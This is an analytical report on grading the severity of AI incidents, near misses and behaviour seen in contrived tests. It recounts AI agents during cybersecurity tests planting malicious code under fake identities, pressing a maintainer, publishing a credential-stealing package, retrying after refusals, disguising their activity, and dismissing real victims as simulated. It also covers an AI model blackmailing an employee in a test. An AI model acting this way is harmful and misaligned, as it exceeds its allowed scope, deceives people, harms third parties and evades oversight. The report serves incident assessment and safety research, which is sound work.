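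An alert leads to information sharing or support, while escalation leads to a coordinated response. A near miss can lead to an alert at most, unless it meets the third criterion or is part of a severe pattern. Under the eighth criterion, the assessor considers how widely the failure could recur, not how bad the accident would have been, so a near miss that could have killed ten people and one that could have killed a million would both lead to an alert.

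The third criterion works like the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report every case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such automatic triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Whoever writes the list of triggers judges the likelihood once, so assessors don't estimate it for each event. That should make them more consistent, but a new type of danger can't trigger immediate escalation until someone adds it to the list. Assessors could also disagree about whether an attempt to steal a model's weights counts if a security control stopped it.

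### What the test on ten incidents found

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation and two to an alert, and they discarded three.

The clearest near miss involved Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which give software access to a service. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual severity at 2 to 3, but thought it could have reached 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. The incident led to an alert, but it would have led to escalation if criminals had found the database first and caused severe harm in several countries.

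In another case, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and they already knew some toxicology, so Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at the first criterion, without considering how many people the plot could have killed. Checking for AI involvement first keeps unrelated crimes out of the system, but it means weak evidence of AI's involvement in a mass poisoning gets no more attention than weak evidence of its involvement in a burglary.

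The fourth criterion mattered most for harms that build up. Every hour, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated about 6,700 sexualised images of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5, and they escalated the pattern. But they report that it didn't reach level 4 in any one category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the escalation seems to have depended on a broader judgment that another assessor might not share.

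The test shows that the framework can sort incidents into three groups, but it doesn't show that different people would sort them the same way. The team that designed the framework also chose and assessed the incidents, and it acknowledges that other assessors might judge them differently.

### Inferred severity in MIT's tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The model scores each event in 13 categories of harm, using five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An event with no reported harm in a category is rated negligible there, so the caught insulin error would get the same rating for physical harm as an app that recommended the wrong film.

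The tracker's data also include a rating for "inferred" severity, which might seem to solve this problem. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 export, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity in each of ten harm categories. The paper describes inferred severity as additional severity inferred from information about the incident.

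That description could mean two things. The model might be inferring harm that probably happened but that the report didn't mention, such as victims' losses from a scam when an article describes only the fake video. The rating would then estimate actual severity. Or the model might be inferring harm that could have happened but didn't, in which case the rating would estimate potential severity.

The published figures fit the first meaning somewhat better. Giudici and colleagues calculated an index that rises as more of a category's ratings fall at the severe end:

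| Type of harm | Direct | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.368 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.358 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.351 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.277 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the model's output reflected the worst credible outcome, the figure for physical harm would probably rise more, because people can often think of a realistic way for an accident to injure someone. Reports are more likely to leave out financial losses and privacy breaches than physical harm, which could explain why those figures rose more. This is weak evidence, since many of the incidents may have had no realistic chance of injuring anyone.

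The tracker's method also suggests that it was not designed to rate potential harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the model first identifies reported harms, then rates them in a separate step. On a page for viewing individual incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the scores as covering "reported direct and indirect" harm and doesn't mention inferred harm.

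An inferred rating well above the direct one could still help researchers find events that deserve a closer look. But it can't replace a grade for potential severity unless the rater also records the imagined outcome and its probability. Two near misses could both have an inferred rating of 5 even if one had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and the other had a 0.01% chance.

Even ratings of reported harm are uncertain. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm, and their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.31. Several language models scored as high or higher, but they were compared with ratings the experts had agreed on after discussion, which may be easier to match than one expert's independent ratings. The experts used only evidence in the reports,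 so the pilot doesn't show whether people would agree about harm that didn't happen.

### Which outcome, and how likely

The schemes give graders very different instructions about harmless events:

| Scheme | Outcome to consider | How to judge its likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, serious hazard | Any serious harm, from one death to a disaster | "Plausibly", with no number |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Only what happened | Not needed |
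| California, deception by a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Materially increased" risk, with no number |
| Escalation framework, immediate escalation | None, because the type of event is enough | Decided when writing the list |
| Escalation framework, near miss | The same failure in other systems or countries | No number |
| MIT tracker, inferred severity | Not specified | Not specified |

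The EU's rule and the escalation framework's list should be easiest to apply consistently, because the grader mostly has to establish what happened. But the EU's rule leaves out almost all near misses, and the list covers only a few types. The OECD's definition covers far more, but two graders could follow it correctly and disagree about the insulin error because they had different probabilities in mind.

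A regulator could add a probability threshold to California's approach. For example, it could require a report if, just before a barrier stopped the event, there was at least a one-in-1,000 chance that it would kill more than 50 people. Companies would still have to estimate that chance, often with little data, but a regulator could then compare two companies' estimates to see whether they disagreed about the danger or only about the meaning of "plausible".

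## Grading AI agents' actions that were blocked or reversed

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so a single run can include one action that a control blocked, another that a person caught and a third that went through. To grade a stopped action, the grader has to work out what accident it could have caused and which barriers remained, as with a near-overrun or a caught overdose. The grader also has to estimate what the agent would have done next.

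### Five harmless endings

An agent's action can end with little or no harm in at least five ways:

| How the action ended | What limited the harm | What the grader should check |
|---|---|---|
| A permission check refused it | A control designed for the purpose | How reliably the check refuses such actions |
| A person stopped it | Someone's attention | Whether it was that person's job to look |
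| The agent made a mistake | No barrier | Whether a correct attempt would have worked |
| Staff restored a backup | Recovery after the damage | What the backup couldn't restore |
| It succeeded but happened to hurt nobody | Luck | Who else it could have affected |

Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's customer database. If a permission check blocks the command, the company knows that at least one barrier works. If the command fails because the agent mistyped the database's name, the result is equally harmless, but there may have been nothing to stop a correctly typed command. The mistyped command should usually get the more severe grade, although a log might record both as errors.

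A person's approval can be a weak barrier if requests are frequent. Users approve 93% of permission requests from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to the website Penligent's summary of Anthropic's account. The rate for dangerous requests could be higher or lower. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous and users approve 930. The 70 they refuse could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them. A company needs to know how often its users refuse dangerous requests before it counts their approval as a strong barrier.

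### An attempt to get malicious code approved

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents try to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from ordinary public use. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

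In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent had searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and coincidental matches led it to this unrelated project. It wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the simulated network. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

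A grader first has to decide what counts as one event. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents, because most belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. Adding up a grade for each action would therefore count much of the same danger several times. Counting runs instead gives nine out of 43 for Mythos 5 (21%) and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind. For this grade, the most sensible unit is the whole attempt on the maintainer's project.

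### What stopped it and what was left

The maintainer refused the code, so the barrier that stopped the attempt was the maintainer's review. But SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer. Replies from two of the agent's accounts made the student doubt his conclusion, but he tested the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious.

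A maintainer's review is a planned barrier, while a student who takes an interest in the project is not. If the maintainer would have found the malicious code without the student's warning, the student made little difference to the outcome; otherwise, the attempt failed largely by luck. Nobody can repeat the maintainer's decision without the warning, so two graders could reasonably disagree about which is true.

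Even if the maintainer had approved the code, someone would still have had to release it and users would have had to install it. Some users might have scanned it first or run it in isolation. GitHub, which hosts the project, might also have intervened, since it suspended an account that an agent used in another run. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, but stopping them would not have removed code that the project had already accepted.

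AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. That fits "minimal" barriers on the ARMS group's scale for airlines. A grader who thinks the accident was avoided only because the student happened to be involved would choose "not effective".

The outcome depends on the rule, even if every grader starts from the moment the agent submitted the code:

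| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Most probable | Probably no harm, because someone rejects the code |
| Most credible accident | The maintainer approves the code, and it runs on some users' computers |
| Worst credible | The code steals passwords or access keys that open users' other systems, if this is likely enough to meet the threshold |
| Worst conceivable | The stolen keys lead to attacks on far more widely used software and, through it, on essential services |

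### How widely people use the software

All the harmful outcomes in the table depend on how many people would have installed the malicious code. SC Media names the project but doesn't give its number of users. If d is the number of downloads a month and t is the number of hours before someone removes a malicious release, then about d × t / 720 downloads would include it, because a 30-day month has 720 hours:

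| Downloads a month | Removed after an hour | Removed after a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 42 | 1,000 |
| 95 million | 132,000 | 3.2 million |

The outcome in the last row is plausible. Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* describes how attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package with about 95 million downloads a month. Google dates the wider campaign between February and May 2026.

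Downloads overstate the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download a package many times while other users keep an older version. By 24 March, the security firm Mandiant had reported more than 1,000 affected online software environments, according to Dream. That is a large number of victims but a tiny fraction of 95 million, so a grader should estimate the number of compromised systems instead of using the download count.

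Suppose the grader treats fewer than 100 compromised computers as a minor accident, 100 to 10,000 as major and more than 10,000 as catastrophic. Combined with the ARMS group's values, these categories show how much the number of users could change the grade:

| Compromised computers | Minimal barriers | Only luck prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
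| More than 10,000 | 500 | 2,500 |

Disagreement about the student multiplies the value by five, while the number of users can multiply it by 25.

An ARMS grader would consider only this project. An organisation deciding whether to run more tests should also consider other projects the agent could have chosen, because it chose this one by coincidence. The organisation should weight each project by how likely the agent was to choose it, as an airport would weight larger aircraft by how often they land. A popular project may have more people checking its code, which would make the attempt less likely to succeed.

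### A malicious package that ran on 15 systems

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents Anthropic found. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems before stopping on its own.

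In the remaining incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, during an attack on a fictional company. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. The code copied the security company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into that company's systems.

Several barriers had failed by then. According to its prompt, Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The model first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Nobody was monitoring the run live. PyPI's automated security removed the package, but only after the 15 systems had run it. In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that the session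 timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package.

The barriers differed most at publication. The software project required a maintainer's approval, but Gooding notes that the agent could publish straight to PyPI.

Luck also limited the harm from the package. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The package was new, so few other people had a reason to install it. If 15 ordinary businesses had run it instead, more of them might have lost credentials.

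OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says the models' malfunction "directly caused unauthorized access". The attempt on the maintainer's project only threatened such access, so the package case has the higher actual severity. Its potential severity could still be lower, because the project's existing users would have had a reason to install the next release. If there were enough of them, the rejected code was more dangerous than the package that ran.

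### Whether the agent would have tried again

Blocking an AI agent's action doesn't necessarily end the danger, because the agent may try again instead of stopping or asking for help. By contrast, a nurse who learns that she has prepared the wrong dose doesn't usually look for another way to give it.

Let r be the chance that the agent tries again after a refusal, and h the chance that any one attempt gets through. If these chances never change, the probability that the agent eventually succeeds after its first refusal is:

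rh / (1 − r(1 − h))

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through:

| Chance of trying again after each refusal | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% |

The barrier is equally strong in every row, but the danger ranges from slight to certain. Limiting the number of attempts can greatly reduce the danger. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions before the agent carries them out, and after three consecutive refusals the tool prompts the user to decide what to do. If an agent with a 90% chance of trying again had only two more attempts after its first refusal, its chance of success would fall from 31% to about 8%, not counting anything the user then approved.

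Anthropic tested how auto mode would have handled the three incidents and, in a limited number of repeats, what the models did after a refusal:

| Model | Actions auto mode would have refused | Usual response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, and auto mode refused again |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

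A single refusal would probably have ended Opus 4.7's attack. Stopping Mythos 5 might have taken many refusals, although Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped it. The internal model was the least persistent after a refusal, but auto mode would have refused so few of its actions that the harm might still have occurred.

The agent in the AISI case also persisted after the student challenged its code, editing its earlier activity to look harmless and continuing to ask for approval. The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project but didn't necessarily stop the agent from looking for another target. A report on a blocked action should therefore state both what stopped the action and what ended the run.

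If the maintainer had approved the code, the agent's persistence would have mattered less, because the maintainer could have released it and users could have installed it without the agent doing anything more.

### Repeating a run from the same point

Investigators can sometimes estimate what an agent would have done by repeating part of its run. They keep the record of everything it had seen and done up to a chosen point, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often it stops. The results vary because the model chooses its next action partly at random.

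Anthropic used this method on the internal research model. In the original run, the model recognised a real company's name, decided that the company was outside its task and stopped the attack. In July, Anthropic had cited this as one reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so a grader who relied on the original ending would have been reassured by a rare outcome.

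The 5.5% figure covers only ten further actions, so it isn't the model's chance of ever stopping. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, about half the runs would stop within 120 actions. But if the model had settled on a conclusion it was unlikely to revisit, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The grade depends on whether the model would have stopped late or continued the attack until something else ended it.

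Researchers can also use repeats to learn what the behaviour depends on, by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real. It stopped in 14% of repeats with a neutral insertion and 5.5% without one. Unless that difference was due to chance, adding any text at all may have changed the result.

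Anthropic replayed several points in Mythos 5's run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A grader who counts an instruction as a barrier should therefore check when the agent last received it.

The conditions of the test can matter as much as the model. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding its original target had gone down. In a fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The model then broke into another organisation's system. A working way to quit might have been the most useful barrier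 in that case, although a list of security controls would probably omit it.

In longer repeats, another Claude model simulated the responses from websites and other systems, so they can help estimate what an agent would try next, but not whether a particular maintainer would have approved its code. Language models also judged many of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, so the fall from 5.5% to zero is better evidence than the 5.5% itself.

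Another limitation is that the repeats started from the point where the internal model recognised the company. By then its record already contained a long attack, which may have made further attacks more likely. The repeats therefore estimate the chance that the model would continue from that point, not the chance that a new run would reach it. If 2% of new runs reached that point and 94.5% of those continued, about 1.9% of all new runs would do both. More repeats from the same point would make the 94.5% more precise but would not help estimate the 2%.

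Results from one model may not apply to another. Continuing another model's run from the same point, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of repeats, while Claude Opus 5 never did. But they might never have reached that situation in their own runs.

### When someone undoes the damage

An action that someone later reverses has usually done some damage already, so its actual severity isn't zero. The amount of damage depends partly on how long the action went unnoticed. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch the test as it ran.

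Anthropic took much longer to find some of its incidents. It identified the first three in July, though the earliest dated from April. Its first search missed the January incident, which it found in August. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure told Anthropic that they hadn't detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The lack of a report from an affected organisation is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened.

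A grader can use the time to detection to estimate the effect of a longer delay. The malicious package ran on 15 systems in about an hour. At the same rate, it would have run on 360 in a day. The true number would probably have been lower, because security scanners tend to install new packages soon after they appear. But other users might have found the package if it had stayed up.

Copying data is harder to reverse than deleting a file. PyPI could remove the package, but it couldn't take back the credentials Mythos 5 had already collected. The security company could replace those credentials to prevent further access, but that wouldn't undo what the model had read in the meantime. In the other case, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users and deleted an account. A backup might restore the account, but it couldn't make the addresses private again.

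Recovery can also be incomplete. Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 customer records, and the previous night's backup restores 9,800. The actual harm is the loss of the 200 newer records and the hours without a working database. The potential harm is the loss of all 10,000 records, which would have happened if the backup had failed.

The grader also needs to know whether the same agent could have deleted the backup. If it had permission to change both the original data and the backup, one mistake could have destroyed both, so the backup was a weaker barrier than its success suggests. Some backups exist only by chance. In an incident Penligent mentions, a model deleted shared branches of code because it misunderstood the scope of its task. A developer might still have had a copy on a laptop, but the organisation shouldn't count on that next time.

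### The severity levels developers publish

Anthropic has published colour ratings for the three incidents it investigated in depth, from green for the least concerning behaviour to red for the most. It calls the ratings subjective, and each model gets three:

| Model | Ratings | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Red, red, orange | Ignored strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Yellow, green, orange | Misread the evidence, but showed some concern about real effects |
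| Opus 4.7 | Green, yellow, yellow | Knew the company was real, but didn't check whether it had permission |

The colours rate how worrying the model's behaviour was, not how much harm it did or could have done. Opus 4.7 has no red or orange ratings, but in July Anthropic had called that model's attack the most serious of the three by impact. Someone who used the colours to decide which victim to help first could choose the wrong one.

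Ratings of behaviour can also change long after the harm is known. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. After further analysis, including the repeated runs, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

For simulated tests, Anthropic uses a simpler yes-or-no category called "severely harmful action", which includes faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system. This should be easier to apply consistently than a colour, because the grader can check what the agent did. But a fake identity that fooled nobody counts the same as a break-in that exposed a database, and malicious code counts the same however many people use the software.

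## Giving a real-world severity to behaviour seen only in tests

When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, a real maintainer could have approved it. Many pre-release tests instead use people and websites that researchers wrote or another model simulates. A *contrived test* is a pre-release test in which researchers set up a situation to bring out a particular behaviour. Nothing the model does in such a test can hurt anyone. A pharmacist grading a caught overdose knows that the patient and the ward were real, but someone grading a contrived test has to imagine both the harm and how it would happen.

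### Four parts of the grade

A grader can divide the problem into four parts:

- **Harm:** how bad the action would be if it were real (H).
- **Situation:** the chance that a task in ordinary use leads to a situation like the one in the test (q).
- **Behaviour:** the chance that the model would act the same way in that situation (a).
- **Barriers:** the chance that nothing would stop the action before it did harm (b).

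The expected harm per task is then:

q × a × b × H

Harm corresponds to the severity axis of a risk matrix, and the other three parts multiply to give the likelihood. A test measures only the model's behaviour under the test conditions.

Suppose an email assistant in a test discovers that the manager who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him in 80% of runs. The developer expects customers to give the model a billion tasks a year. A grader might make these estimates, all of them invented:

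| Part | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation, per task | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Behaviour | 5% | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| Barriers fail | 10% | 30% | 90% | 9 |
| Harm per victim | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | 100 |

With the central estimates, the situation arises 100 times a year, the model makes 20 threats, and six reach their target. The expected harm is $600,000 a year. The expected harm would be $50 a year with all four parts at their lowest and $7.2 billion with all four at their highest.

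Uncertainty about how often the situation arises contributes most to this range. If more testing showed that the model would make the threat in exactly 20% of such situations, the ratio of the highest total to the lowest would fall from 144 million to 9 million. If the developer instead learned exactly how often the situation arises, the ratio would fall to 14,400. Studying what agents encounter in customers' offices would therefore improve this grade more than running the test again.

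A grader could also mistake the 80% from the test for the likelihood of harm and choose "frequent" on a risk matrix. With the central estimates, the chance that a task ends with a threat reaching someone is 6 in a billion. Blackmail would count as a credible outcome if the threshold were one in a billion tasks, but not if it were one in 100 million.

The estimates of how often a situation arises and how often the model misbehaves in it must also refer to the same set of cases. Agents will often learn a damaging secret about someone who could shut them down, but less often will they also have no legitimate way to reach their goal, as in the test. Suppose that only 1% of the cases with a secret leave no alternative, and that the model resorts to blackmail in 80% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its average rate across all cases with a secret is about 1.3%. A grader who combined the frequency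 of all these cases with the 80% from the test would overestimate the harm by a factor of about 60.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The invented example resembles Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", which *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the test, a model played an AI assistant pursuing an objective for an organisation. It learned from an email that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair with a colleague, and it used this to blackmail the employee.

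According to Summerfield and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. These choices probably raised the rate of blackmail, and they make the situation rarer in ordinary use. A grader therefore can't apply a model's blackmail rate in this scenario to office assistants in general.

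The study is still useful for identifying a hazard. It shows that a model can find compromising information in ordinary emails, connect it to a goal and write a threat. A company could reasonably respond by requiring review of any email an agent sends to staff. That decision needs much less evidence than a likelihood rating, because the precaution is easy to adopt and also prevents other mistakes.

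To estimate likelihood, researchers would have to change one feature of the test at a time. They could give the model a manager it could appeal to, remove the threat to its objective, or replace the affair with a harmless fact. If the blackmail rate fell from 80% to 1% when the model had someone to appeal to, the grader would mainly need to know how often real agents have no one to appeal to.

### The objection that tests prompt what they find

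Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare such studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that chimpanzees and gorillas combined signs in meaningful ways. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, may involve a similar mistake. Researchers write a story in which an unethical act is the obvious way to reach a goal, then count it as evidence of scheming when the model commits that act. The result is little evidence of what the model would do in a less contrived situation.

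They also argue that the story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other. But if the conflicting instructions were to finish a task and to shut down, the same inconsistency could look like resistance to human control. And since a model can play many roles, its behaviour in one story may not predict its behaviour elsewhere, just as playing a gangster doesn't predict how an actor behaves at home.

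A grader needs to know how often a failure would occur in real use, which the blackmail study doesn't estimate. Anthropic presented the study as a stress test, and an engineer who loads a beam until it breaks isn't estimating how often beams break in houses. The study is still defensible as a stress test, because a single genuine failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model always follows its developer's rules.

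The comparison with an actor is weaker, because companies also give models roles, and "assistant to a company" is one of the most common. If the model has much the same role in real use as in the test, the grader wants to know how it behaves in that role. The comparison is stronger when the test gives the model an unusual character or tells it to pursue a goal at any cost.

Researchers can also make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The scenarios varied in how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement, which helps show what the behaviour depends on. But even a realistic test doesn't show how often the situation occurs in real use.

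Real incidents provide better evidence on that point. In the July 2026 tests that AISI disclosed, agents attacked real people, although the exercise wasn't designed to test whether they would. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but for a routine evaluation of their hacking ability, so such situations do arise in cybersecurity testing.

### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

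AISI used that incident to design a new test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often OpenAI's models would attempt a *supply-chain attack* without being asked. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, for example when someone hides malicious code in a package they use.

A model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has to break into a specified computer and read a hidden file. The agent appears to have internet access by accident. In most scenarios, it starts with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the results of the agent's commands. They switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block harmful hacking.

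In a typical attack, Astra found that the target used a component whose name matched or resembled that of a public software project. It studied the project's maintainer, wrote malicious code, created a fake identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code. Sometimes it submitted harmless contributions first to gain trust.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. "Completed" is slightly misleading, because Souly and colleagues counted every attempt to deliver malicious code, including those the simulated maintainer rejected. But some runs ended while the agent was still trying to solve a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

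### How far the objection applies

Souly and colleagues found no sign that the prompts encouraged the attacks, and the summaries of earlier work did not suggest attacking. The test therefore differs from a story in which blackmail is the only option. But the instructions for writing the scenarios described the kinds of situation likely to bring out the behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate for cybersecurity tasks in general.

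The scenarios also put some pressure on the agent. In one published example, the agent has spent 19 hours on the task without getting in, and its instructions include "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The instructions list two networks as in scope, and the agent's own network and the scoring computer as out of scope. They don't mention the public internet.

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of that omission by taking the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and adding one sentence, which said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to four of 49 (8%). Much of the original rate therefore depended on an ambiguity that a careful user could remove. The remaining 8% is harder to attribute to the test, because Astra was breaking a clear rule. Both rates are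 relevant to a grader, since some users write careful instructions and others don't. If half of users included the sentence, the average for these ten scenarios would be about 30%.

The test also left out a barrier that some users would have: a human supervisor who might refuse permission. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. However, an agent working overnight with nobody watching could easily get such a reply in real use.

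Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave the test to eight models and read their reasoning to see why they held back when they did:

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
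| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. It might attack more often if creating a fake account were easier, so its score deserves less confidence. A more capable successor might also overcome the obstacles.

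For Mythos 5, a grader can compare the simulation with real events. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 21% of runs. In the simulation, it reached the most serious stage of an attack in 60%. The simulation seems to overstate how often Mythos 5 would act this way in an ordinary cybersecurity test, as expected, since its scenarios are modelled on the worst case. But the two rates are within a factor of three of each other, and most guesses about how often the situation arises are much less accurate than that.

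Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 difficult cybersecurity tests a year and accidentally leaves the internet connected in 1% of them. If Astra attacks in 29.2% of those 100 runs and maintainers accept one in 20 of its attempts, the laboratory should expect about 1.5 successful attacks a year. Using GPT-5.6 Sol instead would divide that number by 4.6. Reducing the rate of connection mistakes from 1% to 0.1% would divide it by ten, whichever model the laboratory used. The damage from each attack would depend on how many people installed the software.

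### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it works out that its surroundings are artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness. With *simulation awareness*, the model concludes that the people or computers it is dealing with aren't real. It may then attack because it expects no harm, which makes the danger look greater than it is. With *evaluation awareness*, the model concludes that someone is testing whether it behaves well, and the danger is underestimated if it therefore holds back from an attack it would otherwise have made.

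Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of runs. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. These shares limit what the attack rates can reveal about runs in which the model didn't say this. If r is the share of runs with such a statement, then:

overall attack rate = r × (rate in runs with the statement) + (1 − r) × (rate in the other runs)

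Neither of the rates on the right can be below 0% or above 100%, which gives these limits:

| Model | Runs with the statement | Overall attack rate | Possible attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 32% | 0% to 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 7% | 0% to 9% |
| Mythos 5 | Below 10% | 60% | 56% to 67% |

Statements about fabricated results can explain little of the overall rate for Mythos 5. Astra's two percentages alone are compatible with any behaviour in the other 11% of runs. Separate attack rates for the two groups of runs would help, although a model can suspect something without writing it down.

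A grader still shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model said its victim was simulated. During the July incident, Mythos 5 said this about a real maintainer. To investigate, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

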